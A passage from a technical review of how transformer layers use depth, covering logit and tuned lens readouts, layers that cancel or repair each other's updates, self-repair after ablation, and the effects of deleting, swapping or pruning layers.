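Training lowers the left side, so it favours updates with negative dot products. Each layer then resembles a step of gradient descent, except that it changes the state instead of the weights.

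The argument holds only for small updates. Suppose the state is a single number h and the loss is its square. At h = 1 the gradient is 2. For an update of −0.1, the formula predicts a loss of 0.8, and the true loss is 0.81. For an update of −3, it predicts −5, but the true loss is 4, so an update that points against the gradient has raised the loss from 1 to 4. Gahtan and colleagues report that updates in Llama 3.1 8B average 37% of the length of the state, so the terms the formula omits may matter there.

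Jastrzębski and colleagues measured the cosine between updates and gradients in four image networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. The cosine was negative for every block (a few layers that share one addition), and in the deeper networks it was more negative for later blocks. The later blocks also made small updates, while in two of the networks the first block's update was up to twice as long as the state it was added to. They concluded that early blocks build representations and later ones refine them. Consistent with this, the last blocks mainly corrected borderline images, where a change of less than 10% in probability would flip the classification.

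A strictly iterative process applies the same function repeatedly. Jastrzębski and colleagues tested for this by running the last block of a trained 110-layer network 20 extra times, scaling its output to keep the states from growing too large. Accuracy on the borderline test images rose from 43% to 53%, a gain of only about five images out of about 51. The loss fell on training images but rose on test images.

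They also trained a 110-layer network in which all blocks from the fifth onwards in each stage shared their weights. It did poorly at first but improved once each repetition had its own normalisation. Its error on CIFAR-10 was then 6.62%, compared with 6.99% for an ordinary network with about as many parameters and 6.13% for the full network, which has three times as many. Repeating one block therefore achieved a little under half of the reduction in error that comes from using separate blocks. On the harder CIFAR-100, the shared version did slightly worse than the ordinary network of its size.

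### Updates and gradients in a language model

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, repeated the gradient test on one language model, the 32-layer Pythia 6.9B, using about 16 million tokens of text. At every layer, the cosine between update and gradient was negative at least 95% of the time, but it was small, at most 0.05 in magnitude.

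To see what chance would produce, they drew random vectors with 8,388,608 entries, the number in a full sequence of 2,048 states. Only 5% of pairs had a cosine below −0.0006, and nearly all the cosines between real updates and gradients were lower than that. This comparison understates what chance can produce, because random vectors spread evenly over all directions while real updates and gradients concentrate in some of them. If they varied along only a thousand directions, chance alone would give a cosine below −0.05 about 5% of the time. But chance would also give positive values half the time, so the consistently negative cosines are good evidence that updates tend to lower the loss.

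The small cosine limits what we can conclude from this. At −0.05, only 0.25% of the update's squared length lies along the gradient, and the rest has no first-order effect on the loss. Some of the mismatch is unavoidable because the gradient depends on the actual next word, which the model can't know in advance. Even so, most of what a layer writes could be almost anything, including intermediate results for later layers, without changing the test result.

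### Reading a prediction from a middle layer

Iterative inference also implies that a middle layer should already hold a draft of the final prediction. In 2020 nostalgebraist proposed a simple way to read it, called the logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to an earlier state:

LogitLens(h_l) = Norm(h_l) W_U

Here W_U is the matrix that turns the last state into a score for every token. Using the formula is equivalent to setting all remaining updates to zero. Applying it at every layer gives a series of next-token predictions called a prediction trajectory. In GPT-2, these predictions converged fairly steadily to the model's final prediction.

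Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, used the same kind of readout on 4,000 pieces of text in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For roughly a third of the texts, the top prediction in the bottom few layers already matched the model's final answer, and the share rose quickly from layer 10. The researchers described these predictions as settled early and the layers as refining a prediction. When a feed-forward block changed the top prediction, the new word was usually a compromise between the block's output and the existing state, and seldom the word ranked highest in the block's own output. Even in the last layer, 66 of the 100 changes that the researchers examined by hand were to a word with an unrelated meaning.

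The logit lens works badly on several other models. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the lens's top prediction in more than half of the layers was often the most recent input token. The lens also systematically favoured some words. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the average prediction at most layers differed from the final layer's average by 4 to 5 bits. By comparison, the averages of a small and a large Pythia model differed by 0.0068 bits.

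Their tuned lens corrects for this with a learned adjustment at each layer:

TunedLens_l(h_l) = LogitLens(A_l h_l + b_l)

The vector b_l approximates the average of the updates from later layers, and the matrix A_l accounts for layers that express the same information in different coordinates. Belrose and colleagues trained both to reproduce the model's own final prediction rather than the correct next word, so that training would not push the lens to learn facts the model does not use.

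Belrose and colleagues ran Pythia 12B on the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*. Once the model had processed "It was the best of times", the tuned lens gave confident predictions from early layers onwards. The researchers suggest that the model has partly memorised the passage, so a few layers are enough to predict it. On less familiar text, the predictions usually take more layers to settle.

Across whole datasets, the tuned lens predicts better at deeper layers. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, found the same steady improvement in Mamba and RWKV, language models that add updates to a running sum but do not use standard attention. This extends the finding beyond transformers, but the improvement is limited evidence about what the layers do, because each layer has its own trained lens. As long as the states keep old information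 and gain some new information, a lens trained on a later state should do at least as well as one trained on an earlier state, whatever the layers in between are doing.

An untrained readout avoids this objection. Brothers, Tien and colleagues applied the logit lens to GPT-2 XL on 330 English idioms with the last word missing (*Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference*, 2024). The median loss on the true last word fell almost continuously through the 48 layers, whether the model's final answer was right or wrong. The loss on individual idioms could still have risen and fallen between layers.

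### Early guesses and sudden changes

The early predictions are often only guesses at common words. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) sorted tuned-lens predictions by how frequent the predicted token is. In Pythia 6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of first-layer predictions but only about a third of final ones. Around 80% of those early guesses had changed by the last layer, as had close to 100% of early guesses at rarer tokens.

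The matches in Geva and colleagues' one-third therefore don't show that the model had finished processing those tokens in the bottom layers, since a match there can occur because the final answer happens to be a common word. To show that a prediction is settled, one would have to stop the model at that layer, or disturb the later layers, and check whether the prediction stays the same.

Whether a trajectory looks smooth or sudden also depends on the measure. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams*, compared middle states with their own final state and with a bank of competing final states from other contexts. A state can turn towards its own final state, and come to match it better than the competitors, while its straight-line distance to that final state hardly changes. They also showed, with a simple mathematical model, that a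 gradual turn can eliminate many competitors at once. A sudden change in the top predictions therefore doesn't prove that a single layer made a decisive change.

### Do harder problems use more layers?

If models use their depth to build on earlier results, a problem with more steps should need more layers, and the later steps should happen in later layers. Csordás and colleagues looked for this mainly in Llama 3.1 70B. For each layer l, they skipped it at every position up to a random point in the answer and recorded how much the updates at later positions changed. They used this effect, e_l, to compute an average depth:

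depth score = (sum of l × e_l) / (sum of e_l)

The score would be 40.5 if all 80 layers had the same effect, and higher if the model relied more on late layers. It was measured on mathematics problems of different difficulty and on factual questions that chain together different numbers of facts, with 20 random examples for each level. The score did not rise with difficulty in either set.

Other tests pointed to a division near the middle of the network. Skipping a second-half layer at earlier token positions barely affected the computation at later ones, apart from a few layers at the very top. The logit lens began to approach the final prediction at about the same depth. Layer updates pointed partly against the residual state in much of the first half, which Csordás and colleagues interpreted as erasing old content, but mostly reinforced the state in the second half. They concluded that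 the second half mainly adjusts the probabilities for the current token.

They also trained linear maps to predict the states of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 from those of the 1.5-billion-parameter version. They found that layers at the same relative depth matched best, and describe the larger model as a stretched-out version of the smaller one. This result concerns what extra depth adds, but it doesn't establish that the layers refine one prediction, because two models that worked through the same series of distinct steps, one over more layers than the other, would show the same pattern.

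Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the tests to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Their "effective depth" is the layer at which refinement appears to begin, and it has nothing to do with Gahtan and colleagues' CKA-based measure of the same name. They found it at about the same relative depth in small and large models. It was also no deeper in models trained to write out long chains of reasoning, so those models probably gain from producing more tokens and not from more computation per token. The results for the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B on three tests of increasing difficulty are typical:

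| Sign that refinement has begun | Everyday situations | Grade-school mathematics | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates start to reinforce the state | layer 43 | layer 46 | layer 46 |
| Logit lens has closed half its largest gap to the final prediction | layer 60 | layer 57 | layer 59 |
| Logit lens shares over 30% of the final top five tokens | layer 61 | layer 59 | layer 60 |

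The numbers barely change with difficulty but vary widely between measures. Refinement takes up about the last third of the network by the measure in the first row, but less than an eighth by the other two. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the logit-lens measures are unstable. For one small model, the second measure gave layer 20 on the easiest test, layer 1 on the next and layer 24 on the hardest.

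All these results average over the tokens of an answer, and many of those tokens are easy even when the problem is hard. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, avoided this averaging by using family puzzles with one-word answers. For example, a two-step puzzle says that John is Michael's son and Elizabeth is John's sister, then asks the model to complete "Elizabeth is Michael's ...". The puzzles had two to ten steps, with 100 puzzles at each length, and the models ranged from small versions of GPT-2 to the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4.

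In most of the smaller models, the logit lens began to find answers at the same layer regardless of puzzle length. In several of the larger ones, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, it found answers to short puzzles several layers earlier than answers to long ones. Curth and colleagues then changed one relation in a puzzle so that the model's answer changed, and copied single states from the original run into the new one to see which ones restored the original answer. In longer puzzles, information about the changed relation generally moved out of that relation's position at an earlier layer, so the model combined the relations over more layers.

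Training can strengthen the effect. When Curth and colleagues retrained all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the puzzles, answers to longer puzzles clearly emerged later in the network. But these models lost their general language ability and did poorly on puzzles longer than those in training. When they adjusted only the attention weights, the models kept their language ability and handled longer puzzles, but their answers appeared in the logit lens at about the same depth for every length. Csordás and colleagues likewise found that small models trained from scratch on mathematics used more layers for later steps, while a fine-tuned Llama model mostly did not.

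The negative results hold for broad averages over ordinary benchmarks. They don't show that pretrained models can't use more layers for harder problems, and the puzzle results suggest that some larger models do, to a modest extent.

### Different steps at different layers

The main rival view is that components at different layers carry out different steps of a computation, called a circuit. The best-known example is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues described in 2021. One attention head records at each position which token came before it. A head in a later layer needs that record to find an earlier occurrence of the current token, and it predicts that the token that followed that occurrence will come next. The two heads perform different operations and can't replace each other.

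A circuit can still produce a perfectly smooth prediction trajectory. Suppose the stream has three numbers, all starting at zero. The right word's score is their sum, and the only alternative always scores zero. Layer 1 detects that the sentence needs a name and adds 1 to the first number. Layer 2 finds the people mentioned in the text and adds 1 to the second number, but only if the first is 1. Layer 3 picks out the right person and adds 1 to the third number, but only if the second is 1.

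| | State | Probability of the right word | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| After layer 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| After layer 2 | (1, 1, 0) | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| After layer 3 | (1, 1, 1) | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The loss falls at each of the three layers, and each layer's update has a cosine of −0.58 with the gradient, much larger in magnitude than any value Belrose and colleagues measured. This is iterative inference by both tests, yet the layers do different jobs in a fixed order. A smooth trajectory therefore shows that the output converges, but not whether the layers do the same job.

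Telling the two apart requires an intervention, such as skipping layer 1. In the toy circuit, this leaves the probability at 0.50, because the other layers never act. If the three layers were independent refinements, each adding its 1 regardless of the others, the trajectory would look the same, but skipping layer 1 would leave a probability of 0.88. Such tests are harder to interpret in real models, because later layers sometimes make up for a missing one.

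Both views may be partly right. Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B strongly changes what later layers write, as in a circuit. Layers in the second half have only a weak influence on later ones, which fits independent refinement.

Gupta and colleagues found a different kind of division in Pythia 6.9B. While the model was answering a multiple-choice question with the options A to D, they replaced one layer's state at the answer position with the state from a task that asks whether a text is positive or negative. The model still answered with a letter if the replaced layer was early, but answered "positive" or "negative" if it was past a certain depth. The later layers evidently do not work out again which answers are allowed. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) also found different roles by removing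 layers. Shallow layers mattered most for retrieving information, and middle to deep layers for reasoning. Other researchers divide the network into four such stages.

The best recent evidence for repetition comes from models that make predictions from tables of data. In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) studied six of these models and trained three small versions. One had six separate layers, one had a single layer, and one ran a single layer up to six times. The model that used a single layer once was clearly worse than the other two. The model that repeated its layer performed almost as well as the six-layer model, with 20% of the parameters. Balef and colleagues conclude that depth in these models mainly serves to repeat a computation.

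But a layer can do a different step on each pass even when its weights stay the same. All three rules in the toy circuit could sit in one layer, with the extra condition that each acts only while its own number is still zero. Only one rule would then apply on each pass, in the original order, and repeating the layer three times would produce the same trajectory as before. The looped model shows that six different sets of weights are unnecessary for these tasks, which is compatible with either view.

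Balef and colleagues' tests on the six existing models are more informative about what trained layers do. Repeating certain layers slightly improved some of the models, as we would expect if layers refine a prediction. Swapping layers generally hurt, and in most of the models later layers did not make up for the loss of the first, which suggests that layers perform specialised steps. Balef and colleagues describe the two views as "non-competing". Their looped model was small, and it is unknown how far the result carries over to large language models.

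Predictions that get worse in later layers are harder to explain as simple refinement. In Curth and colleagues' puzzles, almost every model assigned less probability to family words in the last few layers than just before them. Phi-4-Reasoning had the largest drop. On ten-step puzzles, the logit lens found the right answer up to 50% of the time in its middle layers, but the model's final answer was right only 10% of the time, and its top choice was often a blank line to fill in. Curth and colleagues think this is partly because the model was trained to expect a different prompt format. A monitor that read only the last layer would have missed many correct answers that were readable in earlier layers.

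## Layers that cancel or repair one another's output

If one layer writes something into the residual stream and the next layer takes most of it out again, the state ends up close to where it started, even though both layers made large updates. A comparison of the states before and after the pair would miss this. Two lengths help to reveal it. The path length adds up the sizes of all the updates, and the net displacement is the size of their sum:

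path length = ‖f_1‖ + ‖f_2‖ + ... + ‖f_L‖

net displacement = ‖f_1 + f_2 + ... + f_L‖ = ‖h_L − h_0‖

Suppose the stream is two numbers wide and starts at (10, 0).

| Layer | Update | Size of update | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 3) | 3.0 | (10, 3) |
| 2 | (1, −3) | 3.2 | (11, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 3) | 3.0 | (11, 3) |
| 4 | (1, −3) | 3.2 | (12, 0) |

The path length is 12.3 but the net displacement is only 2, and the first and last states point in the same direction. Nothing that layer 1 wrote remains at the end. But suppose layers 2 and 4 act only when the second number is 3. Skipping layer 1 would then also stop layer 2, and the run would end at (11, 0) instead of (12, 0). A small net change therefore doesn't mean the layers did nothing.

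*The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures* (2025) measures how much a token's path bends by dividing the path's length by the straight-line distance between its ends. The ratio is about 6 in the example, but a high ratio is weak evidence of cancellation. Thirty-two updates of equal length at right angles to one another give a ratio of 5.7 without any cancellation. If each update instead has a cosine of −0.2 with the next, the ratio rises only to 7.2. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) found that paths bend more on reasoning tasks than on changes of wording. Paths also bend when layers add new content, so finding cancellation requires comparing the updates themselves.

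### Neighbouring layers that oppose each other

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026; earlier version presented at NeurIPS 2025) computed the cosine between the updates of every pair of layers at each token, and averaged it over about 100,000 tokens. They did this for seven families of open models. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, the updates of neighbouring layers had an average cosine of about −0.2, and in some pairs it was as low as −0.4. The updates of layers further apart were mostly at right angles or reinforced each other. The opposition between neighbours was strongest in the first two-thirds of the network. CKA scores between updates could not have revealed this opposition, because they ignore sign.

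If the two updates are equally long and their cosine is −0.2, the second removes a fifth of the first. The average also hides two clusters, with most of the individual cosines near −0.2 and a smaller group near +0.1, so Patrawala and colleagues count any cosine below −0.1 as a correction.

Random vectors in a 4,096-dimensional stream would almost never have a cosine as low as −0.1, but real updates concentrate in 500 to 800 dimensions, which makes such a value more likely by chance. The researchers therefore also compared each layer's update at one token with the next layer's update at a different token. These cosines averaged about zero with a standard deviation of 0.033, so −0.1 is about three standard deviations below the mean.

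The opposition develops during pretraining. OLMo 7B showed no consistent sign of it 5% of the way through training. It appeared in the middle layers by 21%, after about half a trillion tokens, and then grew stronger and spread. Two OLMo 2 models showed the same pattern. So neither the architecture alone nor later fine-tuning produces it.

To test for a causal link, Patrawala and colleagues rescaled one layer's update in the next layer's input, from zero to twice its normal size. The next layer's opposition grew almost linearly with the size of the update, but began to weaken when they scaled the update beyond about three times its normal size. When they removed the update entirely, the next layer often wrote something in the same direction as the missing update, especially early in the network.

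They then asked whether the next layer shrinks the whole update or removes only parts of it. For this they computed the layer's Jacobian J, a matrix that predicts how its output responds to a small change in its input. If the input changes by Δ, the state after the layer changes by about

Δ + JΔ

They took the eigenvectors of the symmetric part of the Jacobian, (J + Jᵀ)/2. When Δ lies along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the response's component along Δ is λΔ. An eigenvalue of −1 means the layer cancels the change in that direction, 0 means it leaves the change as it is, and 0.5 means it increases the change by 50%.

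For 50 pairs of updates with correction, the eigenvalues for the 50 directions along which the earlier update was largest clustered around −1 and 0.5, so the next layer fully reversed some directions and reinforced others. For pairs without correction, the eigenvalues clustered around 0. These directions cover only a little over 15% of the earlier update's squared length, so the result is weaker evidence about the rest of the update.

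Cancelling a direction doesn't always delete the information in it. Suppose one layer adds (1, 0) and the next responds with (−1, 1). The first coordinate returns to its original value, but the second now carries the same information. A layer whose Jacobian has the rows (−1, −1) and (1, −1) would respond this way, and both eigenvalues of the Jacobian's symmetric part are −1. A probe trained on the first coordinate would lose the signal whether the layer deleted the information or moved it.

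### Why would a layer undo the previous one?

Patrawala and colleagues suggest a "propose-and-reject" explanation, in which a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer uses context to remove the wrong ones. For example, at the end of the number 1,808,202, a layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the first two. They did not test this explanation directly.

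Counts of corrections give some support to the idea that tokens whose meaning depends more on context need more correcting. In text generated by Llama 3.1 8B, a line break had 12.4 corrections on average, compared with 7.6 for the word "sustainability" and none for the marker that opens the text. In a separate test on long documents, every extra 1,000 tokens of context added about one correction. But even ordinary words have about eight corrections across the model's 31 pairs of neighbouring layers, so context can explain only part of the total.

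A simpler explanation is that normalisation removes the state's length from each layer's input, so a layer may write too much and the next one may trim the excess. The researchers checked this against models that normalise differently. Gemma 2 normalises each block's output as well as its input, which should make overshooting less likely, yet its layers oppose each other more strongly than Gemma 1's. OLMo 2 normalises each block's output instead of its input and still shows the effect. Trimming would also shrink the whole update, which doesn't fit the two clusters of eigenvalues.

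The effect is absent in GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models. Patrawala and colleagues suggest the reason is dropout, which randomly sets some of each block's output to zero during training in both designs. This is a guess, because they did not train otherwise identical models with and without dropout.

### Self-repair after a component is removed

The corrections above happen in ordinary runs. When researchers remove a component, later components often make up for part of the loss by changing their output, which is known as self-repair. Researchers measure it by comparing the component's direct effect on the answer's logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) with how far that logit falls when the component is removed. If a component adds 0.5 directly and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later changes have repaired 0.3.

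In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured how later layers' direct effects changed when they replaced one layer's attention output with its output on other prompts. They used a 32-layer Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters and 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. The response was strongest in the middle layers, where later changes offset about 70% of the drop in the logit.

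Part of the repair came from later attention layers that contributed more than before. The rest came from late feed-forward blocks that normally suppress the leading answer but now suppressed it less. Earlier work on GPT-2 had attributed such backups to dropout, but the Chinchilla model was trained without it. McGrath and colleagues also found that early layers had almost no direct effect, although removing them did a lot of damage.

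Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads and measured self-repair on ordinary training text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. Self-repair appeared across model families and sizes, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, removing a head improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda concluded that no single mechanism was likely to explain self-repair.

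One mechanism they found needs no response from any later component. Removing a head usually shortens the final state, so the last normalisation divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. Let S and S' be the divisors before and after the removal, and d the head's direct effect. If nothing else changes,

change in logit = (S/S' − 1) × logit − (S/S') × d

If the logit is 15, the direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio S/S' is 1.02, the logit falls by only 0.21. Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

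Normalisation's share of the repair depends on what one measures. Suppose the answer leads a rival by 4 logits and the head contributes 0.5 to that lead. If the head is removed, the same 2% rescaling reduces the drop in the lead only from 0.5 to 0.43. This may partly explain why later studies, which measured the gap between two answers, found a smaller role for normalisation.

The residual stream state as a whole can also recover from a disturbance. Fernando and Guitchounts moved the state of Llama 3.1 8B to unusual positions at different depths. After a shift in the middle layers, the state tended to return towards its usual path, at least in the low-dimensional projection they used. Addition alone would have preserved the shift, so the updates from later layers must have partly opposed it.

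### Backups and standing opposition

A removal test can make an important component look nearly useless. GPT-2 small has three attention heads that supply the name in sentences like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to ...". When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the correct name's lead over the wrong one changed by only 0.28 from its original 2.57, because eight backup heads made up for most of the loss. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

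The backups are easy to overlook in the intact model. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can match an irrelevant component in its activations, its gradients and the effect of removing it alone. Their method therefore measures how much each head's importance grows after the main heads are removed. It ranked the known backups above other heads with an AUROC of 0.94, while the best method using only the intact model reached 0.67.

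But are backups really dormant? Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most self-repair is opposition already present in the intact model, which removal releases. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the model's judgement of whether a statement is true. They set these neurons to a series of values. At λ = 1 the neurons had their normal values, at λ = 0 they were halfway between the values for a true statement and its false counterpart, and at λ = −1 they had the counterpart's values. The contribution of a later component then followed a straight line,

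E(λ) = a + γλ

where a and γ are constants. A negative γ means that the component works against the neurons' signal. With a = 1 and γ = −1, for example, it contributes nothing in the intact model and 1 when the signal is gone. It would look like a backup that had switched on, although its response to the signal never changed.

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three settings also predicted results at settings in between. Ahmad and colleagues studied a single task and chose components whose weights were linked to words for truth or falsehood, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. In GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, all with negative slopes, and the other three may need another explanation.

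Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, found both kinds of response in the same task and measured how they change with model size. They removed name-supplying heads worth about 0.8 logits from six Pythia models. They then repeated the test with the later heads held at their normal outputs, so those heads could not respond. The table shows four of the models. A negative loss means the right name's lead grew.

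| Model | Direct contribution removed | Loss with later heads free to respond | Loss with backup heads held fixed | Loss with backup and suppressing heads held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the 410M model, removing the heads seemed to do no harm. Most of the repair came from heads that normally suppress the leading name and suppressed it less once it lost support. The 12B model has much less of this suppression to reduce, so more of the damage reached the output. Its backup heads still mattered, because the loss rose by about 0.3 when they could not respond. On this task, the effect of removing a component is a better guide to its importance in the larger models, but still understates that importance. How far this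 extends to other tasks, or to models much larger than 12 billion parameters, is unknown.

### Does the cancellation matter for behaviour?

These measurements are compatible with cancellation having no effect on what the model does. Earlier layers may write too much, and later ones may trim the excess. *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad et al., 2025) proposes a final stage of processing that suppresses irrelevant features, which fits this interpretation.

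Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues found more specific support. In their four smaller models, the logit lens showed the correct name's lead rising above its final value in the middle layers and then falling. During training, suppression broadly grew and shrank with this overshoot, as we would expect if suppression corrects it. This is only a correlation, though, and the measured size of the overshoot depends on the method used to read the middle layers.

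Self-repair may also be partly a side effect. Rushing and Nanda point out that removing a component can put a model into a state that no text would produce and that it never encountered in training. The repair that comes from normalisation can be explained by normalisation's ordinary role of controlling the scale of the stream.

Some of the opposition has a large effect on the output, which counts against the housekeeping view. In Qwen2.5-7B, Ahmad and colleagues found a single component that lowered the lead of the correct verdict by 5.7 logits, summed over a true and a false statement. The model's total lead on the same measure was 18.8 logits. Because they kept only statements that the model judged correctly, this is evidence that opposition changes how strongly the model favours an answer, but it doesn't show whether opposition ever changes the answer.

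The evidence for corrections between neighbouring layers is less direct. The corrections are selective and vary with context, which is hard to explain as simple control of the stream's size. But Patrawala and colleagues measured how the next layer's update responds. They did not block the corrections to see whether the model's output would change, which would be a much better test.

Even when a layer only cleans up an earlier layer's output, a monitor could raise a false alarm. If one layer writes three candidate features and the next removes two, a probe between them could flag a feature that is about to be removed.

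## What happens when layers are skipped, removed or reordered

Similarity scores can suggest that a layer is redundant, but the direct test is to remove the layer and see what the model can still do. Researchers change the layers in four main ways, shown here for a six-layer model.

| Intervention | Layers that run, in order | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting layer 3 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 | Whether the model can do without that layer's update |
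| Swapping layers 3 and 4 | 1, 2, 4, 3, 5, 6 | Whether the order of the two matters |
| Exiting early after layer 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Whether the answer is already available there |
| Pruning layers 3 and 4 | 1, 2, 5, 6, often with retraining | Whether a smaller model can do the same work |

Deleting a layer doesn't change any other weights, and the residual stream carries its state unchanged to the next remaining layer. Pruning makes the deletion permanent, usually to save memory and time. If the model is then retrained, a good score partly reflects what the remaining layers learned during retraining.

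### Image networks that survive deletion

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted single layers from two image classifiers. The first was a 15-layer network without a residual stream, so each layer received only the previous layer's output, and deleting any layer reduced accuracy to chance. The second was a residual network with 54 blocks. Deleting one block made no noticeable difference, except at the few blocks that shrink the image, where accuracy fell modestly.

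Veit and colleagues explained the contrast by counting paths. A residual network with n blocks has 2ⁿ paths, and deleting one block removes half of them, while the ordinary network has only one path to lose. Most paths are fairly short. In the 54-block network, more than 95% of paths pass through 19 to 35 blocks. The error rose smoothly as they deleted more blocks or swapped more pairs at random. An ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged, loses accuracy in the same gradual way as its members are removed.

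Calling the network an ensemble is only an analogy, because the paths through non-linear blocks are not separate models that each produce a prediction. The number of remaining paths also predicts accuracy poorly. Deleting 10 of the 54 blocks leaves one path in 1,024, but the error was only about 20%.

### Deleting and swapping layers in language models

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. Without retraining, the models kept 72 to 95% of their original top predictions. At the low end, more than a quarter of those predictions changed, which is robust only compared with total failure. The middle layers tolerated both changes well, but removing or moving the first layer was catastrophic in every model and left the predictions spread over many tokens. Lad and colleagues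 therefore treat the first layer as an extension of the embedding.

Swapping two middle layers did less damage than deleting one. Two layers that are just matrices, W_1 and W_2, show why:

normal order: x + W_1x + W_2x + W_2W_1x

swapped: x + W_1x + W_2x + W_1W_2x

layer 1 deleted: x + W_2x

Swapping the two layers changes only the last term. If each matrix produces an update at most a tenth as long as its input, the swap changes the output by at most 2% of the length of x, while deleting layer 1 can change it by about 10%. So short updates are enough to make a model tolerate swaps, even if the two layers write entirely different things.

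Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, compared swapping two layers with replacing one by a copy of the other, and measured how much each change shifted the model's output probabilities. In the models he tested, swapping never caused a larger shift than replacement, and in two Pythia models the gap between them grew during training. Two trained layers can therefore work in either order without being substitutes for each other.

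Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, rearranged many middle layers at once, mainly in Llama 2 7B and BERT-Large. They ran these layers in reverse, in random order, or in parallel on the same input with their outputs averaged. In Llama 2, all three versions did less damage than skipping the same layers, so a layer can still contribute when its input comes from a different layer than usual. The parallel result fits the finding of Csordás and colleagues that layers in the second half of a model depend little on one another. But feeding the averaged output back through the parallel layers improved the scores, and the best number of repeats grew with the number of parallel layers. This suggests that some layers do depend on the output of others.

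Replacing the middle layers with copies of the centre layer did by far the most damage, and scores soon fell to chance. The middle layers are therefore not copies of one another, but the damage exaggerates how much they differ, because running the same layer repeatedly pushed the states away from those that later layers normally receive.

Layer order mattered most for mathematics and abstract reasoning. In one word problem from GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, a model with layers run in parallel set up the right multiplication but calculated 16.50 × 3 as 50.50. Reordering hurt Pythia 6.9B more than Llama 2 or Mistral.

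### Four proposed stages

The uneven damage across depth led Lad and colleagues to propose that language models process text in four stages.

| Stage | Proposed job | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine pieces of words and names | Early attention focuses on nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Build up the meaning in context | Probes for word meaning do best in the middle layers |
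| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens become common |
| Residual sharpening | Remove features and candidates that no longer help | Neurons that suppress particular tokens take over |

As an example of the first stage, they found an attention head in Pythia 2.8B that moves information from the earlier pieces of a long word to its last piece. For the second, they trained linear probes to tell whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, such as "bank" in a sentence about a river and one about a robbery. Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell. The logit lens still gave very uncertain predictions at the depth where the probes did best, so the model represented the word's meaning well before its next-token prediction became clear.

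Neurons that promote tokens appear around the model's midpoint and are most common at about 85% of its depth. Lad and colleagues identified them by using each neuron's output weights to check which tokens it would make more or less likely. To test whether such neurons work together, they trained probes on 32 of them to predict whether the next token ends in "-ing". Probes on groups of neurons did better than probes on single neurons, and sometimes better than the model's own top prediction.

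The four stages summarize these trends reasonably well, but the evidence for the boundaries between them is mostly correlational. A probe can find information that the model never uses, and a neuron's weights do not show how much it matters on real text. The fall in probe accuracy is more directly relevant to monitoring, because a linear probe on the last layer would miss some information about word meaning that a probe on a middle layer could read.

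### Block Influence and permanent pruning

In the most widely used pruning method, the similarity score itself decides which layers to remove. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, introduced Block Influence, which measures how much a layer turns the state:

BI_l = 1 − average of cos(h_(l-1), h_l)

The average covers all tokens in a set of sample texts called calibration data. A layer that leaves the direction of the state unchanged scores 0. The method scores every layer and deletes the lowest-scoring ones.

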